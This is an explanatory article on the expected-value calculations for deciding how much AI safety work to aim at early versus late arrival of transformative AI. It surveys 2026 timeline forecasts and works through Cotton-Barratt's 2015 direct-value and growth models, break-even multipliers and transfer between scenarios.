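# How much to weight AI safety work toward early AI arrival: the expected-value calculations

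## What does it mean to weight AI safety work toward early arrival dates?

AI safety work is research, policy and institution-building intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People must finish much of it before AI becomes powerful enough to change the course of civilisation, and nobody knows when that will be. Weighting the work toward early arrival dates means giving the possibility of early arrival a share of money and working hours that is larger than its probability. Those who favour this usually argue that a unit of work does more good if AI comes soon, for instance because few others will have worked on the problem by then. Deciding whether that is reason enough requires an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the probability of each arrival date by the good the work would do if AI arrived then, and compares the results.

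Owen Cotton-Barratt expressed this argument in equations at Oxford in 2015, when most forecasters thought early arrival unlikely. Estimates of its probability have since risen considerably.

Arrival here means the arrival of transformative AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), sets the threshold at dramatic changes to the world as a whole. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord admits that the threshold is vague. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before then, and events are likely to disrupt those that mature later.

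### A forecast, a conditional and a piece of advice

People often conflate three statements about this subject. The first is a forecast that transformative AI will probably come soon. The second is a conditional claim that if it comes soon, a unit of work matters more than it would if AI came late. The third is advice that people should therefore aim their work at the early case.

A person can think early arrival is unlikely and still weight safety work toward it. Someone who gives it a one-in-five chance may plan for it because they think work does ten times as much good if AI arrives early. Someone convinced that transformative AI is two years away may still prefer projects that help only if that forecast is wrong, because they believe two years is too short for any new project to change the outcome. And even if work does more good when AI arrives early, the advantage may be too small to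 make up for a low probability.

Ord attributes much of the disagreement about dates to this confusion. People worried about catastrophe talk about the next few years because arrival then would matter so much and has a decent chance of happening. People with more conservative views reply that arrival in ten to twenty years is more likely. By Ord's own estimates, both groups are right, because the conservatives are reporting plain probability while the worried are reporting probability weighted by the stakes or by how much people can do about it.

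Anyone who runs the expected-value calculation takes the forecast from elsewhere, as an input. What remains in dispute is the conditional and the advice.

### Marginal impact

The conditional is a claim about marginal impact, which is how much one more unit of work changes the chance of a good outcome in a given world. A "world" is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives at a particular time. The unit can be a year of one researcher's work or a million dollars, as long as it is the same in every world being compared.

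Suppose that a hundred additional researcher-years would raise the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 60.5% if transformative AI arrived early, and from 80% to 80.1% if it arrived late. The marginal impact of that work is 0.5 percentage points in the early case and 0.1 in the late one. It doesn't depend directly on the starting chances of 60% and 80%. Extra work doesn't necessarily help more in a more dangerous world, since the danger might be of a kind that nobody can do much about. Marginal impact also differs from the value of the field as a whole, since earlier researchers may have achieved a great deal and left little for the next one to add, or achieved little and left the best opportunities open.

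The expected impact of a project is the sum, over all arrival dates, of the probability of each date times the project's marginal impact if AI arrives then. Founding a research field, training students or finishing a doctorate takes years to pay off, as Ord points out, so nearly all the value of such work lies in worlds where AI comes late. Advice to a company about a model it will release next spring is valuable mostly in worlds where AI comes early. Aiming work at a particular arrival date means choosing the projects whose marginal impact is highest if AI arrives then.

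### Timelines as distributions

The probabilities in that sum come from what people in the field call timelines. The calculation needs a probability distribution over arrival dates, though people often state their timelines as a single date ("my timelines are 2030"). Replacing the distribution with its midpoint would put all the weight on one year, so there would be no question of how to weight early dates against later ones.

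The forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI early, shows how much a single date leaves out. Ord reported it in March 2026 as a distribution over when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Arrival cannot come earlier than now but can come very late, so the distribution has a long right-hand tail, which puts the median after the mode.

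Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in nearly two cases out of three.

Confusing the mode with the median has already caused misunderstanding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

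Ord's own distribution has the same shape but is more spread out. It covers the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he kept the median at 2038 and declined to rule out arrival within nine months.

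He argues for such a broad distribution because informed people have disagreed for years and still do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that systems resembling a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to think it very unlikely that the other camp is closer to the truth. This is a reasonable argument for a wide distribution, but it gives little help in deciding where to put the middle, which has been shifting.

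### Forecasts at the end of 2026

A decade ago, median forecasts put advanced AI decades away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Machine-learning researchers gave later dates, with a 50% date of 2058 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2019 survey, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). By 2023, researchers' median date had moved earlier, to 2047.

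These dates depend heavily on how the event is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when they were asked about the full automation of labour instead of high-level machine intelligence. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, so much of that gap probably reflects how people answer surveys. Comparing two forecasts can therefore mislead if the reader hasn't checked which event each one dates.

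Current forecasts predict the arrival of at least five different things. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus answer Barnett's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To qualify, a single unified system must pass a list of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. In October 2025 the site's estimate was October 2033; by the middle of 2026 the estimated date was almost three years earlier.

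Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put a comparable-sounding event twenty years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their median forecast as 2050 for the year when more than half the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

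Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the 2050 figure. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) had underestimated it even more. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel he sat on, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class problem until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. However, these errors mostly concern what AI can do. Most forecasters correctly expected no large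 effect on GDP or employment by now, and Ord's definition of transformative AI depends partly on such effects.

Another way to choose the event is to start from the decisions people can still influence. Levin argues in a post on the blog Multiplier (2026) that timelines should refer to the period when the most important decisions about AI get made. Levin mostly defers to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose dates for the full automation of AI research and development are early. But Greenblatt assigns only about 15% of the importance of decisions to the years before 2029, and 40% to the years after 2036. Someone who accepts both sets of figures expects full automation well before most of the important decisions.

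The newest forecast also gives the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates several times in 2026. In the spring, its forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier (*q1 2026 timelines update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened theirs sharply (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Their probabilities that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

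The largest single reason Lifland and colleagues gave for their new dates was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a probability of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November. The new dates are therefore sensitive to one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down. Still, the several methods they tried all give dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

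| Forecast | Event | Chance of early arrival | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026, in Ord | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% by January 2029 | 2030 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | about 20% within five years | 2038 |
| Greenblatt, 2026, in Levin | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028 | March 2031 |
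| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First general AI system, by a fixed list of tests | 25% by March 2028 | November 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | – | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | varies by forecaster |

All but the last of these predate the November news.

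### A running example

A simplified example makes the argument easier to follow than full probability distributions would. It assumes a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives around 2028 (the short-timeline world) and a 75% chance that it arrives around 2036 (the long-timeline world). These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The 25% is close to several estimates made before November, but Lifland and colleagues would now call it too low, and a LEAP panellist with a median of 2050 would probably call it too high. The example also uses a single year to represent the long right-hand tail of the distribution, so it leaves out worlds where transformative AI arrives in 2060 or never.

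If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects a world much like today's, with the same US president, leading companies and main technologies. By 2035, he suggests, some of those companies may be gone after an investment bubble burst, China may lead in chips, and unemployment may have made AI a bitter political issue. A safety plan built around the people and techniques of 2026 could fit conditions in 2028 well but hardly fit those in 2035 at all.

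With only two worlds, the expected impact of a unit of work has two terms:

expected impact = 0.25 × (marginal impact in the short-timeline world) + 0.75 × (marginal impact in the long-timeline world)

Under these figures, the long-timeline world is three times as likely as the short-timeline one, so transformative AI will probably not come soon. Any case for aiming at 2028 therefore has to rest on the marginal impacts of safety work in each world.

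## How large must the impact multiplier be to outweigh a low probability?

In the running example, work aimed at 2028 has the higher expected value if it would do more than three times as much good if AI arrives in 2028 as work aimed at 2036 would do if AI arrives in 2036. A few lines of algebra give the threshold for any other probability.

### The general equation

In symbols, the expected value of an action *a*, such as a research project, a hire or a grant, is

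V(a) = Σ p(t) × m(a, t)

where p(t) is the probability of arrival at date *t* and m(a, t) is the action's marginal impact in that case. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, published a version with two periods, where *m* is the probability that one more unit of work solves the safety problem. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives the same rule in words and remarks that people have paid far more attention to which dates are likely than to which dates they can do most about.

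Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates probability from impact, but it examines only impact, which it calls leverage. In this literature, "higher leverage" therefore doesn't mean higher expected value.

In a post on Multiplier, Levin works through a case with four periods, using Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance instead of arrival probabilities. Levin guesses that work does three times as much good in worlds where AI arrives before 2029 as in those where it arrives from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much where it arrives after 2036.

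| Period | Weight | Multiplier | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The guessed multipliers alone move the years before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and admits that they may be totally wrong.

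### The break-even multiplier

With two worlds the equation becomes simple enough to solve. Let *p* be the probability of the short-timeline world, and suppose for now that each project helps only in the world it aims at. Write m(S) for the marginal impact of short-aimed work in the short-timeline world and m(L) for that of long-aimed work in the long-timeline world. Then

value of aiming short = p × m(S)

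value of aiming long = (1 − p) × m(L)

and aiming short has the higher value when

m(S) / m(L) > (1 − p) / p

The left-hand side is the impact multiplier, and the right-hand side is the break-even multiplier, which equals the odds against early arrival. If the chance of early arrival is 25%, the odds are 3 to 1 against, so the break-even multiplier is 3.

In the earlier illustration, a hundred researcher-years were worth 0.5 percentage points if AI came early and 0.1 if it came late, which gives an impact multiplier of 5. At a 25% chance of early arrival, aiming short is worth 0.125 points in expectation and aiming long is worth 0.075. At a 10% chance, aiming short is worth 0.05 points and aiming long is worth 0.09, so aiming long is better, although the work is as effective as before in either case.

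| Chance of the short-timeline world | Break-even multiplier | Break-even multiplier if the chance is one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 49 |
| 5% | 19 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 8.1 |
| 25% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.96 |

The break-even multiplier rises steeply at low probabilities because *p* is in the denominator. Once the long-timeline world has a 95% chance, it can hardly become more likely, but the chance of the short-timeline world can keep halving, and each halving doubles the multiplier and adds one. Small errors at the bottom of the table therefore change the threshold a lot. Revising *p* from 25% to 26% barely changes it, but revising from 1% to 2% cuts it by about half, and probably no forecaster can tell a 1% chance of transformative AI from a 2% chance.

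Most of the forecasts from 2026 fall in the range where the break-even multiplier changes slowly with probability. Ord's figure of about 20% within five years gives a multiplier of 4, and Kokotajlo's 28% by January 2029 gives about 2.6. Lifland and colleagues' November range of 35% to 65% before 2028 gives multipliers from 1.9 down to 0.5. These forecasts date different events, so the multipliers are only roughly comparable. When the multiplier is below 1, long-aimed work is the better choice only if it does more good in its own world than early-aimed work does in its own. At 65%, it would have to do nearly twice as much.

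A project can clear the threshold and still achieve nothing in most cases. In the running example, AI arrives late three times out of four, and work aimed at early arrival is then wasted if it has no value in that case, even if it was the right choice. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this puts people off. If someone reasonably gives early arrival a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the chance will usually seem in retrospect to have been far below 1%, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a mistake.

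The break-even multiplier can be lower than the odds against early arrival, because some of the remaining probability may belong to worlds in which neither project matters, such as those where transformative AI never arrives. If the chances were 25% for 2028, 60% for 2036 and 15% for never, the odds against 2028 would be 3 to 1, but the break-even multiplier would be 0.60 / 0.25, or 2.4. Cotton-Barratt left worlds without transformative AI out of the analysis because current work probably matters less there.

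The threshold also depends on the alternative project. In Levin's table, the product for the years before 2029 is 45, which is higher than for any single later period but lower than the later periods' total of 58. A project aimed at the years before 2029 would therefore beat a rival that helps only between 2029 and 2032. It would lose to one that helps equally well at every later date, but few projects do.

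People are usually unsure of the multiplier as well as the probability. The correct multiplier is then the expected impact of short-aimed work divided by the expected impact of long-aimed work, not the average of the possible multipliers, as Cotton-Barratt notes in an appendix footnote. Suppose a unit of short-aimed work is worth 10 if AI arrives early, while a unit of long-aimed work is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19 if AI arrives late. The multiplier is then either 10 or about 0.5, and the average is 5.3, which is above the 3 needed to favor aiming short. But the expected impact of long-aimed work is 10, the same as that of short-aimed work, so the correct multiplier is 1 and aiming long is three times as good. Averaging the ratios gives far too much weight to the case where long-aimed work achieves very little, which is the only case where the ratio is 10.

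### Marginal and average impact

Both impacts in the comparison are marginal, meaning they measure what additional work would achieve. *EA Concept*, an introductory article from the effective altruism movement, illustrates the difference between average and marginal value with water and diamonds. Water is worth much more on average, but one more diamond is worth more than one more unit of water because diamonds are scarce. Effective Altruism Concepts' *thinking at the margin* applies this to choosing between problems. The problem that should get the most resources in total may not be the best place for additional ones, if it already has many and each addition achieves less than the last. So even if the long-timeline world deserves most of the total work on AI safety, the short-timeline world could still be the better target for the next researcher.

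Dividing a field's total impact by the number of people in it probably overstates what an additional person would add, since people tend to take up the most promising work first. Suppose that a field of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, an average of 0.01 percentage points per person. If 500 people would have had an 8% chance, the other 500 added only two percentage points between them, or 0.004 each, which is less than half the average.

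An error of that sort would do no harm to the multiplier if it were the same size in both worlds, since it would cancel out. There is little reason to expect that. Here is an invented case in which it changes the decision:

| | Short-timeline world | Long-timeline world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 1,000 | 5,000 | |
| Reduction in risk from all their work | 10 points | 20 points | |
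| Average per person | 0.01 | 0.004 | 2.5 |
| Added by one more person | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 |

The break-even multiplier in the running example is 3. A new researcher who went by the averages would aim at 2036, but should aim at 2028, where one more person adds much more.

The mistake can also go in the opposite direction. If a few well-placed people could do nearly everything that can be done at short notice, the average impact per person in the short-timeline world would be high, but one more person would add almost nothing. Sometimes a person adds more than the average, for example by bringing a research group up to the minimum size it needs to be useful.

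### Projects that help in both worlds

Most real projects have some value outside the scenario they target, which the calculations so far have ignored. People can choose their projects but not when transformative AI arrives, and the same project may be useful whether it arrives in 2028 or 2036. Delaney judges, for example, that policy work with the US government matters on almost all timelines.

Two more quantities cover this. Let τ be the value of short-aimed work if AI comes late, as a share of what long-aimed work would have achieved there. Let σ be the value of long-aimed work if AI comes early, as a share of what short-aimed work would have achieved. Each project now has a value in both worlds:

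value of aiming short = p × m(S) + (1 − p) × τ × m(L)

value of aiming long = p × σ × m(S) + (1 − p) × m(L)

Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives a new break-even multiplier:

((1 − p) / p) × (1 − τ) / (1 − σ)

The correction factor is (1 − τ) / (1 − σ), where 1 − τ is the share of value lost by aiming work at early AI when AI comes late, and 1 − σ is the share lost by aiming it at late AI when AI comes early. If τ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the break-even multiplier in the running example falls from 3 to 3 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 1.9.

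| τ (short-aimed work if AI comes late) | σ (long-aimed work if AI comes early) | Break-even multiplier at p = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Transfer helps the case for aiming short only if it is unequal. When τ and σ are equal, they cancel, but the larger they are, the less the decision matters. With an impact multiplier of 5 and no transfer, aiming short is worth about 67% more than aiming long. If both kinds of work kept 90% of their value in the other world, the advantage would shrink to less than 3%, and a researcher would do better to choose by talent or interest.

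The values 0.5 and 0.2 are illustrative. Greenblatt thinks that short-aimed work generally transfers better than long-aimed work, which would put τ above σ. One mechanism, according to Forethought, is that direct work for early arrival builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late. Delaney adds that switching from a short focus to a long one is easier than switching back, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. He makes an exception for community building and other plans that need many years in sequence, since nobody can rush them at the end. Only the benefits that short-aimed work leaves behind, such as skills, software or colleagues, belong in τ. If a researcher spends 2027 preparing for early arrival and starts long-aimed work in 2029, the 2029 work itself doesn't count, because it would have been possible anyway.

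τ can even be negative. Cotton-Barratt worried that a large body of work premised on early AI might look silly when AI failed to arrive on schedule, and make it harder to win attention for the later danger. A safety-minded team that helped build powerful AI on the theory that it was coming soon anyway could do worse damage, by bringing the danger closer. The last row of the table shows that even modest harm of this kind raises the threshold well above 3.

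*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a practical example of choosing work under uncertainty about dates. It assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including the arrival of very capable AI before the end of the decade. It concludes that frontier companies need an "anytime" approach, one they could put in place if AI came soon, so it concentrates on measures that fit into current AI development and leaves more foundational research out of its scope. In the terms used here, this favors work with a high m(S) and probably a decent τ, since a safeguard that works on today's systems may go on working if their successors are built in a similar way. But the plausibility of short timelines isn't enough to justify this choice. At a 5% chance, which many people would call plausible, foundational research with the same transfer in both directions would have the higher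 expected value unless the impact multiplier were above 19.

A compromise project, designed to be useful whether AI arrives early or late, can have a higher expected value than a project specialised for either case. Suppose the impact multiplier is 3 and each specialised project is worth nothing in the other case, so the two have equal expected value. A compromise that did 70% as well as the specialist in each case would be worth 40% more than either of them, and it would be worth more than either at anything over 50%. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the field might want a portfolio of separate efforts instead of a single strategy that handles both cases well. That is better advice when compromises are poor, or when the multiplier is far from break-even. At a multiplier of 9, a compromise would need to do more than 75% as well as each specialist to beat the project specialised for early arrival.

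### What the equation leaves open

None of this algebra produces the impact multiplier. Marginal impacts are inputs to the equation, like the forecast, and two people who agree on *p*, τ and σ can still disagree about whether a unit of work does twice or twenty times as much good if AI comes in 2028. The usual argument for a high multiplier is that far fewer people will have worked on safety by then. Forethought replies that later dates give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides a number to compare with 3 or 1.9. Getting that number requires a model of how the chance of success depends on the amount of work, and Cotton-Barratt's paper supplied the first such model.

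## What did the first explicit model assume and find?

Cotton-Barratt defined AI as coming "soon" if roughly human-level artificial general intelligence arrived within 20 years, and "later" if it took between 20 and 70. Counting from 2015, those periods end in 2035 and 2085. He put the boundary where he thought sensible strategies start to diverge, and left readers free to move it. If AI came soon, the useful work was direct research, perhaps with bold assumptions about what the AI would look like so that at least some cases were covered. If it came later, slower approaches could help, such as encouraging people to take up careers in safety.

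In the comments on *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum post that announced the paper, a reader asked what research aimed at AI arriving soon would involve. The paper's author suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI turned out to learn values easily. He thought all of this might prove useless but could still be worth trying.

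The paper contains two models, designed to err in different directions. One ignores any effect of today's work on how much work other people do later, and the other assumes that effect is very strong.

### The direct-value model

If extra work today doesn't change how much work others do, its marginal impact depends only on how the chance of success rises with the total amount of work. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt treats the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the total adds the same benefit. The 2015 paper also uses this rule. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/r, where r is the total relevant work, past and future, that people will have done by the time they need a solution.

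Writing S for the soon problem and L for the later one, the comparison is

value of soon-aimed work / value of later-aimed work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two windows. The ratio of the n terms compares how relevant today's work will be to each problem. The ratio of the r terms has L on top because a larger total makes each addition less valuable. For example, if safety gets 3,000 researcher-years in total when AI comes soon and 30,000 when it comes later, one more researcher-year raises the chance of success ten times as much in the soon case. Cotton-Barratt expected the later problem to get many times as much work, because people would have decades longer to do it and the world would be richer.

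Uncertainty about the totals changes this ratio. The paper notes that the calculation should use the expected value of 1/r for each problem, not the expected value of r. Suppose the later total is equally likely to be 6,000 or 54,000 researcher-years. The average is still 30,000, so dividing one average by the other would give 10. But the expected value of 1/r is about 1/10,800, which makes the correct ratio 3.6. The smaller total accounts for most of that expected value because an extra researcher-year would count for more in a smaller field.

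### Nearsightedness

The n terms stand for what Toby Ord called nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what it will involve and how best to deal with it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and might then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy was the better target. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

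Neither problem has arrived yet, so today's work on either one loses some value, and the model uses the ratio of the shares kept, n(S)/n(L). If work on the soon problem kept 50% of its value and work on the later problem kept 10%, the ratio would be 5. If they kept 15% and 10%, it would be only 1.5. The ratio can even fall below 1, because researchers preparing for early arrival may have to bet on a particular AI design, while people preparing for late arrival can build up money, influence and supporters, which Ord thought were especially resistant to nearsightedness.

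The past decade provides one test, with a mixed result. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, expected general AI to use designs far different from those of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built on deep neural networks, so years spent making such networks safe and transparent might be wasted. The leading systems of 2026 are deep neural networks, so anyone who avoided the subject for that reason made a mistake. But Ord points out in the Forethought essay that nine years earlier there were no large language models, nor the transformer design they run on. A safety researcher in 2015 could have chosen to work on neural networks but could hardly have prepared for large language models. One case doesn't give a value for n, but it shows that people can be nearsighted about which work will go out of date.

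### The estimates and the result

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the paper. The last row of the table is for the growth model described below.

| Ratio | How gathered | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | Eight estimates, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work now, n(S)/n(L) | Five, without discussion | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
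| Total work by the date of need, r(L)/r(S) | Five, without discussion | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | Five, without discussion | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrives within 70 years, it has about an 18% chance of arriving in the first 20. Half the estimates of this ratio were between 0.17 and 0.22, but at least one researcher thought AI was more likely to arrive in the first 20 years than later.

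Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work does about three times as much expected good if people aim it at early arrival. The impact multiplier is 1.5 × 10 = 15, well above the break-even value of about 4.5 (1/0.22).

Most of that 15 comes from the guess that the later problem will receive ten times as much work. With the other medians unchanged, work aimed at early arrival stays ahead as long as the r ratio is above 3, as it was in four of the five estimates. But if the respondents compared averages when they should have compared expected values of 1/r, the true ratio could be much lower. With the example's ratio of 3.6, the result falls from 3.3 to about 1.2.

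An appendix adds a ratio, which the simple model leaves out, for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. If the later problem's difficulty might range over six powers of ten and the soon problem's over only three, doubling the work is half as likely to solve the later problem as the soon one. Multiplying or dividing a result of 3.3 by 2 would not reverse it.

### The growth model

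The direct-value model assumes that today's work has no influence on future work, an assumption Cotton-Barratt himself called particularly questionable. Someone who writes a good paper or starts a research group may draw in other people. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists this kind of capacity-building as a reason to work on later risks.

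So he went to the opposite extreme. In the growth model, past work drives future work, and the total done on each problem grows exponentially until people need the solution. Raising the total by 1% therefore leaves it 1% higher at every later date.

Suppose researchers have done 100 researcher-years of work on the soon problem and 300 on the later one. One more researcher-year is a 1% increase for the soon problem and a 0.33% increase for the later one. If the later field grows a hundredfold before AI arrives, its total reaches 30,000 and the extra year becomes 100, which is still 0.33%. With logarithmic returns only the percentage matters, so the length of the growth period makes no difference.

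The algebra shows the same thing. If h is the work done so far, g the growth rate and T the time until people need the solution, the total at that time is h × e^(gT), and

chance of success = constant + c × ln(h × e^(gT)) = constant + c × ln(h) + c × g × T

where c is what one unit of log-work adds. Extra work today changes h, which is in a different term from T. Its marginal value is c/h whatever the date, and the comparison becomes

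value of soon-aimed work / value of later-aimed work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

With the medians, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later-aimed work is about 50% more valuable. The impact multiplier has dropped from 15 to 3, which is below the break-even multiplier, still 4.5.

The 0.66 comes from a mismatch between past work and the probabilities. In the growth model, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when each problem's share of past work matches its share of the probability. By the median estimates, the soon problem had 18% of the probability but had already received 25% of the work, slightly more than its share.

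Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the model's assumption of endless self-driven growth is probably unrealistic and favours work aimed at later AI arrival. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project argued that a movement could grow by double-digit percentages a year, but only until the most easily reached people had joined. If growth continued at 20% a year for 45 years, 300 researcher-years would become more than a million. The model also assumes that work on one problem never encourages work on the other, and Cotton-Barratt did not know how that affects the answer.

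Growth matters for both problems but more for the later one. In the running example, a researcher-year aimed at the later problem adds one part in 30,000 to the final total if it leads to no further work, and one part in 300 if it sets off exponential growth, a hundredfold difference. For the soon problem, the difference is thirtyfold, from one part in 3,000 to one in 100. Cotton-Barratt therefore concluded that work on the later problem is useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people should design it for that purpose.

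He expected the truth to lie between the two models. Since 0.66 and 3.3 are on opposite sides of 1, a value between them could favor either more or less focus on early arrival. He said only that the results "weakly suggest" more focus on it, which is about as much as they can support.

### How far the inputs can move the answer

The paper's first conclusion is that work aimed at early AI arrival and work aimed at later arrival have similar value, meaning that neither is more valuable by "several orders of magnitude". An unusually good opportunity of one kind will therefore often be better than a typical opportunity of the other. One way to test this conclusion is to multiply all the lowest estimates together, and then all the highest.

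| | All lowest | Medians | All highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-value model | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Growth model | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The direct-value model's results range from later-aimed work being about eight times as good to soon-aimed work being about 150 times as good, a difference of a little over two orders of magnitude. The conclusion holds if "several" means three or more, but few funders would describe two options that differ by that much as similar.

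Combining extremes like this probably exaggerates the spread. A result of 153 requires the highest estimates of all three ratios to be right, and if the three sets of estimates are independent, only one of the 200 possible combinations contains all three. The estimates may also partly offset each other, because the r terms count only relevant work. Someone who thinks early work on a distant problem loses nearly all its relevance will give a high n(S)/n(L), but will also count less work towards r(L), which lowers r(L)/r(S).

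A fairer test is to keep the probability ratio at 0.22 and pair each of the five n estimates with each of the five r estimates. Soon-aimed work comes out ahead in 19 of the 25 pairings. The median result is again 3.3, and all but the two highest and two lowest results range from about 0.5 to 13. In the growth model, two of the five h estimates favour soon-aimed work and the other three favour later-aimed work.

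Even this may understate the uncertainty. The truth could lie outside the range of five guesses from colleagues at one institute, and the eight probability estimates followed a shared discussion, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent estimates. Cotton-Barratt reported that replacing one person's estimates with another's might change a definite preference for soon-aimed work into one for later-aimed work. "Similar value" is a fair summary if it means within a factor of ten or so, but a choice between the two could still be badly wrong.

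He wanted better estimates of these quantities, since hardly anyone had studied them. According to Kumar, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, recommended $119,670 for a project to produce them. The plan was to measure nearsightedness by how well people had predicted the right response to earlier challenges, and to combine that with expert judgement and existing forecasts. By mid-2016 Cotton-Barratt also wanted to separate scenarios in which one actor gains a decisive advantage through AI from those in which nobody does.

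### Replacing the 2015 probabilities

The institute's median ratio of 0.22 was low even for its time. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, run in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 39% before 2035 and a little over 50% between 2035 and 2085, a ratio of roughly 0.75. Respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors were more cautious, but their medians still imply a ratio of about 0.4. The survey asked people to assume that science would suffer no major disruption, which makes the dates earlier, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

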